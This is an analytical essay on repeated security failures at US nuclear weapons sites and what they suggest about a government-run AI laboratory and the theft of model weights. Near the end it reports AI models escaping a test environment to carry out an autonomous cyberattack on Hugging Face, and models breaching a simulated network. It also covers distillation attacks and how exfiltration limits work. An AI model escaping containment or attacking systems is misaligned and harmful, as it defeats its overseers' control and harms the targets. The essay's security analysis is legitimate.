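In June 2000 Secretary Richardson told senators that Los Alamos staff had not followed security procedures introduced during his tenure, Route Fifty reported. He was right that staff had reported the loss of the drives too late. But the people who used the vault most did not have to sign for the drives, so missing rules explain this case best. Cole (2000), in *Intelligence*, claims that the White House and former Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had rejected a 1997 proposal for a sign-out rule, but the short item cites no source. Missing rules explain the 2007 emails worst, because the senior officials who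 sent them must have known that weapon secrets do not belong in ordinary email.

After the 2006 breach, Los Alamos analyzed its past security findings and traced 76 percent of them to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls, according to GAO. This category is too broad to explain why lapses continued, since it would include both a vault with no sign-out sheet and a manager who never checked whether staff used one. The new contractor also had a reason to blame the systems it had inherited.

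Some rules had little effect. Richardson's 1999 order on computer ports never became permanent policy. By 2001, DOE had a policy for building security into everyday work, but Los Alamos concluded after the Quintana case that it had applied the policy inconsistently.

In 1999, Congress and the Rudman panel mainly blamed divided authority for the lapses. Nextgov reported that Rudman was still complaining in 2000 of too much infighting within DOE. This explanation fits the hard drive case well, because DOE officials, laboratory managers and the university each had a different idea of who was in charge of the team's security. It fits the 2006 case badly, because one person both ran the computers in Quintana's workroom and supervised their security, so authority there was too concentrated. At Y-12, split contracts help explain why one company's guards depended on another company's broken cameras,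 but not why so little was done about the faults, which appeared on a daily list that federal officials also received.

### Overseers who relied on the contractor

Y-12 is the strongest evidence for the view that federal officials relied too much on what contractors told them. Los Alamos had a similar weakness in its self-assessments, which NNSA's local office criticized in fiscal years 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2007, and DOE's independent inspectors criticized in 2008. NNSA offered the contractor nearly $600,000 to improve them in 2007, and the laboratory made progress but missed the target.

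In 2003, 2007 and 2008, the independent inspectors questioned the storage of classified weapon parts outside standard containers and vaults, but GAO found that NNSA's local office had never raised the problem on its own.

Live tests are better evidence of security than contractors' reports, but contractors can corrupt them too. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes mock attacks at Y-12 before 2004. Managers at the guard company, Wackenhut, told officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that registered laser hits, so the system could not count them as shot. The guard force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for these exercises.

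This explanation fits the hard-drive case poorly, because DOE's own inspectors had examined the laboratory's vaults and not objected to the lack of a sign-out sheet.

### Reforms aimed at the last incident

NNSA's security office concluded in 2007 that Los Alamos had answered each incident with new policies and equipment, which steadily improved security but did not address the root causes. The central libraries are the clearest example, since they offered no protection against a drive that an employee brought from home.

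DOE is not alone in changing security policy in response to incidents. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which nuclear security experts in 18 countries named incidents far more often than any other factor as an important reason for recent policy changes.

DOE had a procedure that should have prevented narrow repairs. When inspectors found a deficiency, the laboratory had to analyze its root cause, assess the risk, and compare costs and benefits before choosing a remedy. In fiscal year 2007, however, inspectors found that some of the laboratory's corrective plans lacked a risk assessment, and a year later they found some root-cause analyses inadequate. GAO had reported in 2003 that such plans often did not meet DOE's requirements.

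Unfinished fixes probably account for more of the major lapses than badly aimed ones. The port order would probably have stopped Quintana from using a thumb drive if the laboratory had carried it out. The locking racks bought after an incident in 2002 would probably have done so too, but managers left them unlocked. At Y-12, inspectors had reported broken cameras two years before the break-in.

### Maintenance and money

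Y-12 also best supports the argument that the sites put off maintenance to save money. Los Alamos also had a maintenance backlog, which it estimated at $321.5 million in fiscal year 2007. The laboratory began closing old buildings to reduce the backlog, and said in some of its plans that this would improve security. But of the 77 facilities it counted toward that year's target, only two contained anything classified. One of these had six vault-type rooms, and its replacement had 11. Laboratory officials pointed out that the new building met more modern security standards.

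A lack of money is a poor explanation for the 2006 breach. Los Alamos spent about $188 million on security in fiscal year 2007 and employed more than 900 people in security. It already owned the locking racks, and blocking a computer port with tape or glue costs very little.

Cost did not always explain delays in replacing old systems. Los Alamos tracked its plutonium and uranium with software more than 20 years old. Federal inspectors raised concerns about the tracking system in five fiscal years between 2002 and 2007, but the laboratory did not approve a $3 million upgrade until January 2008.

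### Fear of punishment

Penalties may have discouraged people from reporting lapses. The hard drive case fits this explanation best, since team members did not report the loss for more than three weeks and someone may later have put the drives behind the photocopier. In the Los Angeles Times in 2004, union officials also blamed fear of retaliation, but their claim is weaker evidence because they had an interest in opposing the director's threats to fire people.

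It fits Y-12 badly. Staff there reported the broken equipment every day, and the trouble was that nobody with authority acted on the reports.

### The Hamre Commission and its opponents

The Commission on Science and Security argued that the government's response to the scandals had itself made secrets less safe. Richardson set up the commission in October 2000 to examine all of DOE's laboratories, including those that did little or no secret work. John Hamre, president of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, led its 19 members, who reported to Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, in May 2002.

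Hamre argued in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists are the first line of defense because they handle the secrets, but that they depend on security staff to tell them what foreign spies are after. In his account, the two groups stopped trusting each other after 1999. Security staff thought scientists did not take the threat seriously and wrote ever more detailed rules. Scientists concluded that the rules were meant more to demonstrate compliance than to protect anything. Hamre wrote that people look for ways around rules they see as arbitrary.

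The second part of the argument was that DOE applied its rules too broadly. Hamre described the department's secret work as a few sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of open science. The new measures covered the open science too, which burdened scientists who had no secrets and left the secret work with too little protection. Witkowsky wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that DOE could not compare risks across its sites, so its spending on security had no clear rationale. It was also spending almost nothing on systems to replace its paper-based methods.

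The commission wanted each laboratory's director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer. Headquarters would set standards and check results but leave the methods to the director. NNSA thought it was doing something very similar at Y-12, where the contractor got its freedom but federal officials did not check the results properly. Y-12 is not a fair test of the commission's whole plan, which called for rigorous oversight, but it does show how easily an agency can adopt the popular part, contractor freedom, without the oversight.

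The evidence that the crackdown harmed science is mixed. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at the laboratory and that staff were leaving its main computer-science group. But private companies were offering computer scientists much more money at the time. A loss of trust after 1999 also cannot explain why Lee copied files in 1993 and 1994.

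The Rudman panel put much of the blame on the people who were supposed to follow the rules. Its report described "an arrogant disregard for authority" at DOE and its laboratories, and gave more than one example of officials outlasting a reform (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). In December 1990, a task force appointed by Energy Secretary James Watkins called DOE's oversight of security unacceptable, but the initiatives almost entirely disappeared after a new administration arrived two years later. On this view, people who complain that rules are pointless are often making excuses for not following them.

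Staff neglected rules that clearly had a purpose, which supports the panel's view. Closing unused ports on a classified computer doesn't interfere with physics research, and bad rule-making doesn't excuse the employees who falsified an inventory sheet in 2004. But the laboratories did not resist every control, and in 1999 they themselves asked DOE to bring back stricter document tracking. The commission said it had met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, though few scientists who thought so would have admitted it to a government commission.

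The two arguments overlap only partly. Hamre mostly criticized blanket rules, many of which applied to laboratories without secrets. He wanted stronger protection for the most sensitive work, which is where the panel found its worst examples. Hamre's argument about the harm done by the reforms of 1999 and 2000 is convincing, but the panel better explains why simple controls on weapon data went unfinished for years.

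### Guards, backups and insiders

Adding protection can also fail for reasons that have little to do with attitudes. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He argued that officials are under pressure to be seen to act after a disaster, even when they are unsure what caused it.

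Sagan identified three ways in which extra protection can reduce security, and the weapons sites offer an example of each:

- **Common-mode error** occurs when a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. An added guard may turn out to be working for the enemy, for instance. At Y-12, federal officials at the plant and at headquarters both relied on the same contractor's assessments, so one misleading report could deceive them all.
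- **Social shirking** occurs when people do less because they expect others to do the job. In 2000, managers at Los Alamos assumed that security was mainly DOE's responsibility now that it had a security czar.
- **Overcompensation** occurs when people take more risks because they trust a backup. Los Alamos left its computer racks unlocked because they stood inside a vault-type room.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If *n* guards act independently, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Two guards together therefore have an 84 percent chance of stopping the attack, but five have only about 56 percent and six have none.

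In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn of Harvard University showed how much this depends on the assumptions. He changed the model so that each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level instead of by a fixed amount. Five guards would then have about a 92 percent chance of success, and the force's effectiveness would never fall to zero. Bunn added that a larger force might fight harder because it expected to win, and could assign two people to critical tasks so that no single insider could betray the site.

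Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on the size of these effects. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for common-mode error and shirking, but not for overcompensation. Such a simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave that way. Sagan's work is therefore a good reason to ask whether two safeguards can fail together, but little reason to do without the second one.

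Bunn and Sagan later studied insider threats together, comparing nuclear sites with banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguards. They warned against trusting background checks, since people can change after they are hired or act under threats to their families. Colleagues often fail to report warning signs. In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but their organizations ignored the behavior.

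Bunn and Sagan also thought that employees break rules that conflict with deadlines or seem senseless, and that organizations add such rules after every incident. They quoted an estimate by the security specialist Roger Johnston that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are useless or harmful. The figure looks more like an experienced guess than a measurement, but it supports Hamre's side of the argument. Bunn and Sagan recommended removing the useless rules so that people would respect the rest.

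"A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats" is, as its title signals, drawn from failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many organizations with the same habits never had one. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who wrote it, acknowledged that serious insider threats may well be rare at nuclear sites.

### The case that the record is less bad than it looks

The same selection problem affects the whole history of the weapons laboratories, because an organization inspected often will have more known faults than one inspected rarely. Few institutions receive as much scrutiny as the laboratories. At least 100 reports preceded the Rudman panel. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2008, Los Alamos alone went through four full assessments by DOE's independent inspectors and seven surveys by NNSA's local office, in addition to the work of the Inspector General, GAO and Congress.

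Los Alamos also had many opportunities to make mistakes. In 2008 it estimated that it held about 9 million classified documents that did not require individual tracking. According to a January 2008 GAO report, DOE's database recorded 57 incidents at the laboratory between October 2002 and June 2007 that compromised or might have compromised classified information. That is one a month, or slightly less than one a year for every thousand of the laboratory's roughly 13,000 employees.

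DOE put 37 of the 57 incidents in its most serious class. It ranked incidents by the damage they could do, and this class covered any confirmed or suspected disclosure of weapon data. GAO's examples of the most serious incidents include nine disks that DOE thought staff had probably destroyed. The scare that shut down Los Alamos in 2004 involved no missing secrets, although the official report called the security weaknesses "severe," according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*.

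There is also little public evidence of harm. No public investigation has established that a foreign government or terrorist group obtained a weapon secret through any of the major lapses since 1999. Even the Rudman panel, despite its harsh criticism, admitted that the damage from earlier espionage was unknown and might be unknowable. Baker and Hamilton thought the laboratories had "on the whole" managed the tension between science and secrecy well for decades, with some dramatic exceptions.

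This argument rules out using the number of reported incidents to measure how badly the laboratories protect secrets, but it explains the best-known cases less well. If scrutiny had produced the record, inspectors should have found the major lapses, but most came to light by chance. Agents discovered Lee's copying while investigating a different suspicion, a wildfire led to the discovery that the hard drives were missing, and police found Quintana's documents during a drug search. The activists at Y-12 wanted the guards to find them. Since most of the major lapses were discovered by chance, there may well have been others that nobody noticed.

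The lack of proven harm is also limited reassurance, because losses could have gone undetected. In 2008 Los Alamos individually tracked just over 6,000 classified documents, or about one for every 1,500 that it did not track. If an untracked document had disappeared, the laboratory would probably not have known. Los Alamos also reported no loss of nuclear material between October 2002 and June 2007, but the Inspector General found that staff had not recorded a new container of nuclear material on time. Before they recorded it, someone could have diverted the container without leaving any record that it had existed.

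### Telling a high failure rate from high scrutiny

A useful comparison would measure incidents per person with access, or per classified item, at several agencies that use the same definitions and reporting rules, and record how each incident was discovered. If inspectors found most of them, scrutiny would be a good explanation for the large number of known incidents. But if outsiders kept finding them, or they kept surfacing by chance, the true number would probably be much higher.

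Random checks would help more. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen vault-type rooms a year, without notice, and always tested the same things, the share of rooms with a serious fault would not depend on how much attention Congress was paying to Los Alamos. DOE could then compare that share between sites and over time.

Two independent teams could also inspect the same rooms to estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose the first team found 20 faults and the second found 15, including 10 of the first team's 20. If the second team also caught half of all the faults, there would be about 30 in total, of which the two teams would have found 25 and missed about five. This assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which is rarely true, so the real total would probably be higher. NNSA's local office and DOE's inspectors disagreed so completely about the storage of weapon parts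 that they probably missed some faults even between them.

The most direct method is to test the barriers. DOE could ask employees to try to carry a harmless drive out of a vault-type room and record how often someone stopped them. Bunn proposed using mock attacks in a similar way to measure how well guards perform. People outside the guard force would design the exercises, which is important given the cheating at Y-12.

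DOE's incident database already contains some of the necessary data, but the public sees only fragments. Bunn and Sagan noted that nuclear power plants routinely share analyses of safety accidents through industry organizations, and that nuclear security has nothing comparable. Secrecy limits what DOE can publish, but the department could release rates and methods of discovery without describing any particular weakness.

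### Controls that appear to have worked

The most promising controls reduced the number of items and places that needed guarding. Los Alamos cut its stock of the more sensitive removable media by 95 percent between 2003 and 2008 and put professional custodians in charge of the rest. There has been no publicly known repeat of the missing-disk scares of 2003 and 2004. The laboratory also destroyed nearly 30,000 classified weapon parts between February 2007 and March 2008 by melting them, blowing them up or grinding them into shapes that revealed nothing. It moved its most sensitive nuclear material from nine facilities to one.

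Sealed ports and computers without disk drives also work even when an employee is careless or dishonest. Bunn and Sagan quote Eugene Habiger, DOE's former security czar, as saying that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture." Those proportions seem wrong for the Quintana case, in which a closed port would have done more than further instruction about responsibility. But equipment still depends on people to maintain it, as the guards at Y-12 discovered.

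The sensors at Y-12 did detect the activists. Physical protection in general still looks better than information security, as it did to the Rudman panel in 1999.

Reported incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008). This is weak evidence of improvement because GAO's data ended in June 2007, and GAO thought the period was too short to establish a trend.

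Some of these gains also moved the risk elsewhere. Los Alamos moved the contents of many of its disks to its classified network, and officials acknowledged that this exchanged a physical risk for a computer risk. In 2009 GAO found that the lab did not always manage passwords securely on the network and that users could open more files than their jobs required, Nextgov reported. An insider would have had more difficulty stealing a disk, but could perhaps have guessed a colleague's password and read the same files on the network.

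## What the record says about a government AI laboratory

People who want the US government to take charge of advanced AI often compare the idea with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many of them expect the government to guard AI systems better than private companies do. The later history of Los Alamos and the other weapons sites suggests an argument against that expectation:

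1. A nationalized AI developer would be organized like the weapons laboratories.
2. Security at the weapons laboratories has failed repeatedly.
3. The causes of those failures would carry over to AI.
4. Government control would therefore not by itself secure AI systems.

The repeated failures at the weapons laboratories are nearly enough to show that government control does not guarantee security, because the government controlled the laboratories throughout. The stronger conclusion, that a government AI laboratory would probably suffer similar lapses, depends more on the claims about how the weapons laboratories were organized and what caused their failures. Even the stronger conclusion would not show that private companies are more secure.

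### Who wants a government project, and why

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. He thought security was in some sense reason enough for such a project. If stealing an American model became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, he argued, a private company probably couldn't stop it without extensive help from US intelligence agencies. Researchers would have to accept severe vetting, constant monitoring and work in secured rooms. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that AI companies measured their security against that of "random tech startups."

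Aschenbrenner called the government's competence perhaps the most important open question, and wrote that hardly anyone had tried to answer it. His nuclear examples come mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, so the laboratories' record since 1999 is better evidence of how the government protects secrets today.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. During the original Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union had informants at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, despite tight security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the wartime town as missing from maps, with officials closely monitoring all contact with the outside world.

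Some of the replies accepted that AI models need government protection but rejected a single government project. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed such a project, according to *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025). An article in War on the Rocks (2025) agreed that a full program might be unnecessary, but called expecting companies to defend themselves against a determined state "a recipe for failure".

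According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the question reached a wider public in early 2026, when the Department of War clashed with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of AI. That August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed a government takeover on economic grounds.

### Would it be organized like a weapons laboratory?

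Most of these proposals describe something other than a government laboratory. Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement like the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. He noted that this would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear program does. The commission wanted to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a national project could combine all advanced AI development or back one company.

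Schneier and Sanders propose the arrangement most like the weapons laboratories. They would split OpenAI and Anthropic in two, managing the research side "akin to national labs" and running the computing side like a public utility. But they hope public ownership would make the most important models open and transparent, so their laboratories might have little reason to keep those models secret.

An AI project would therefore probably not copy Los Alamos, but federal officials could easily end up supervising it from outside, as they did the weapons laboratories. Under a contract or joint venture, a company would employ the researchers and officials would oversee the company. Lockheed Martin, one of Aschenbrenner's examples, was running Sandia this way in 1999. At Y-12, this arrangement let officials rely on the contractor's account of its own performance, and they would be no less tempted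 to do so with an AI company.

The government could avoid the problem by employing the researchers directly, but it might struggle to keep them. Schneier and Sanders propose bringing pay into line with the civil service and letting dissatisfied employees leave. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

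### Warheads, uranium and model weights

The weapons laboratories have had repeated security lapses, but there is little public evidence that the lapses led to theft. How much similar lapses would matter at an AI laboratory depends on what a thief could take.

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI laboratory is a model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that make the model work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of the developer's whole investment. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. A country that steals a warhead design has only a plan, and still has to make plutonium or enriched uranium, shape the parts and assemble them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) observes that atomic research required discovery but atomic weapons required infrastructure. Someone who steals weights needs powerful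 computers, but many companies and governments already have those, and running a model takes far less computing than training it.

Uranium is harder to steal than documents or model weights, because a thief has to carry the metal past the guards and the owner can later discover that it is missing. Weights are as easy to copy as a document, but the copy is a working model. Nobody can recall them once they are published. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that publishing the weights of a model capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction could be worse than losing them to a rival superpower, since terrorists could use them too.

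The files are large, often measuring terabytes, but AI Frontiers notes that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. One terabyte is about 1,240 times what Wen Ho Lee put on his ten tapes, but it fits on a drive sold in shops. A developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy. This limit helps only if someone is monitoring the transfers, since Lee spread his downloads over 70 days and nobody acted on them for years.

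Jessica Quintana's copying of files in 2006 is the closest match to a theft of model weights. She had permission to be in the room, and the originals stayed where they were, so the laboratory didn't notice anything missing. Lee's case is almost as close, although he had to move the files to an open network first. The two hard drives that disappeared in 2000 resemble stolen weights in that someone could carry many secrets out in a pocket, but a missing drive is much easier to notice than an extra copy.

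The disks in the 2004 scare never existed, so there was no theft. The Y-12 break-in also has little bearing on the copying of model weights, which an insider or a hacker could do without physically breaking in. It is more relevant to sabotage, since intruders might try to damage the computers in a data center.

AI developers must also protect their research ideas, including methods that improve training. These are more like a warhead design, because a thief still has to put them to use and a person can memorize them. The nearest precedent is the 2007 incident in which senior officials emailed weapon information, and a limit on copying speed would not have prevented it.

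Two features of AI should make a laboratory's secrets easier to protect. Schneier and Sanders point out that an advanced model loses much of its commercial value within months, when a newer one appears, while warhead designs stay in service for decades. A secret is easier to keep for a year than for 30. A developer also has only a few models that need the strictest protection, whereas Los Alamos had millions of classified documents. Sella Nevo, who led a study of model security at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most of the work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights. The strictest rules could therefore apply to small groups. At Los Alamos, the most promising controls reduced the number of things to guard, and an AI laboratory could begin by doing the same.

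But AI models are useful because people can ask them questions, and the answers can reveal information. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers and so gains some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said that six companies based in China had done this on a huge scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Nevo knew of no way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its secrets. The government could keep its best models on isolated networks, but would then lose most of their civilian uses.

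### Which causes would carry over?

The danger from trusted employees would apply most directly to a government AI laboratory. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, which could be longer than a model stays valuable. By some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of the people a laboratory wanted to hire.

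Vetting would not be enough, since Lee and Quintana both had clearances. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA secrets, the agency began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior. A similar two-person rule might have stopped either Los Alamos employee, but only if managers had enforced it, and they had left the computer racks unlocked.

A new project could at least be designed to prevent such failures. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board with the legal power to block the training of a new model, and a team that monitors risks separately from the people managing them. Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve any dispute. Such a process might have helped the people at NNSA whose managers suppressed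 their concerns before the Y-12 break-in. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, but warns that a careless and insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

Well-designed security would still need upkeep, and the weapons laboratories often left repairs unfinished. An AI project would start with newer equipment than Y-12's old sensors, which should help for a few years. But its managers would be under pressure to beat China and could easily postpone security repairs until after the next training run.

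A nationalized developer would also bring its own security weaknesses. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that existing gaps in AI companies' security could compromise a national project. They recommended building a new data center because current ones depend on Chinese parts that someone could have tampered with, but they expected moving production of those parts to the United States to take years. At Los Alamos, the contractor that took over in 2006 inherited the open computer ports, and Quintana used one eight weeks later. A government that bought an AI company would likewise inherit its staff, software and unfixed security problems on the first day.

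*Should there be just one western AGI project*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that a single project would probably make model weights harder for China to steal, but might also prompt China to try harder. The weapons laboratories' record doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

The laboratories already have to protect some advanced AI models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI announced a partnership with the national laboratories in January 2025. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to the newsletter article *The classified frontier* (2026). The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network with no outside connection. Los Alamos uses Venado for work including materials research, weapon-related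 simulation and writing code, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026).

An isolated network makes remote theft much harder, but does less to stop an insider. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* focuses more on the risk to the less protected systems around it, where AI companies and laboratories share data and computing tools. A thief could attack whichever partner had the weakest security. An intruder who wanted only commercial secrets might appear to be spying on the nuclear arsenal, which could provoke a much stronger response. A private developer working alone would not create this second danger, which comes from mixing commercial and nuclear work.

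On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, set up with Amazon Web Services, that will run the agency's first work for the mission. The system is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data, and it will connect NNSA's laboratories and plants.

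The cloud continues the move from disks to networks that Los Alamos began after 2004. Employees can't carry a shared server home as they could a disk, and a central system can record which files each user opens. But a stolen password or a permission that is too broad could expose files from several sites at once. Permissions on the classified network at Los Alamos were too broad in 2009, and the same mistake on a shared cloud would do more damage.

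In December 2025 the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General warned that DOE should establish a comprehensive framework for governing AI. It also described problems that would make such a framework hard to enforce. DOE had no central organization to oversee cybersecurity risks across its sites. Some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from DOE's chief information officer, and some resisted that officer's requests as "unfunded mandates." Officials complained of unclear lines of authority, as the Rudman panel had in 1999.

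DOE was also still adopting the 2020 edition of the government's main catalog of security controls, and some contractors were assessing themselves against older requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable attackers, lists the same catalog among its sources. An AI company that followed the draft might therefore be using newer requirements than some DOE contractors. But the Inspector General was writing about the whole department and did not find that the weapons laboratories' classified AI systems were insecure. DOE said it was preparing an AI strategy that would cover governance and security.

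Some researchers at Los Alamos want to go further. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science" and a new organization inside the laboratories to develop ways of working with AI. The organization would be "insulated" from the structural, cultural and policy barriers that, in the researchers' view, keep the laboratories tied to old methods. Congress tried to insulate NNSA from the rest of DOE in 1999, but the separation was incomplete from the start. Some of the barriers are probably security rules, and it would be unwise to relax those in a unit that holds the most valuable models.

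### Do private developers do better?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of an AI model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This apparently better record is hard to compare with that of the weapons laboratories, which GAO and the Inspector General have spent decades examining and reporting on publicly. AI companies have had no equivalent public scrutiny, so the public knows much less about their lapses.

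Harris and Harris describe a far worse situation. Insiders told them that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher repeated a joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything. Both accounts could be right, because a theft can happen without anyone confirming it. But the allegations are anonymous, hard to check, and come from an investigation that ended in early 2024. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most of the companies had since improved their security somewhat. The allegations are a good reason for concern, but they don't prove that any particular model was stolen.

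Other failures are better documented. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, and intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI had failed to keep the models inside a test environment, although nobody had stolen them. The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, its victim.

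The companies' promises also vary. Some have committed to protecting weights from organized criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Those attackers will also have better tools. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

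Weak penalties are a problem in both sectors. In comments to Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a light penalty for bad security but feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it. At Los Alamos, the new contractor's fine after the Quintana case was tiny compared with its annual fee. A company has a strong financial reason to protect a model worth billions from theft, but its potential losses do not include the harm a thief could do to everyone else.

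The government could also impose better security without nationalization. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and compares four options for AI. It rates the security that self-regulation would achieve as low. Mandatory standards, with inspections and attempted break-ins by government testers, rate high on security but would burden companies the most.

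These ratings are predictions, and the weapons laboratories' record is a reason to be cautious about the high one. Serious lapses happened there even though DOE already had inspections, corrective plans and fines. The break-in tests are the most promising part of RAND's strictest option, because they would measure security directly instead of relying on a company's reports.

Such tests could also begin to provide the missing comparison. Los Alamos and OpenAI have both held the weights of o3, so the same team could try to remove a harmless file about the size of the weights from each, with the same amount of time and inside help. It would take repeated trials to show whether government custody makes a model harder to steal.
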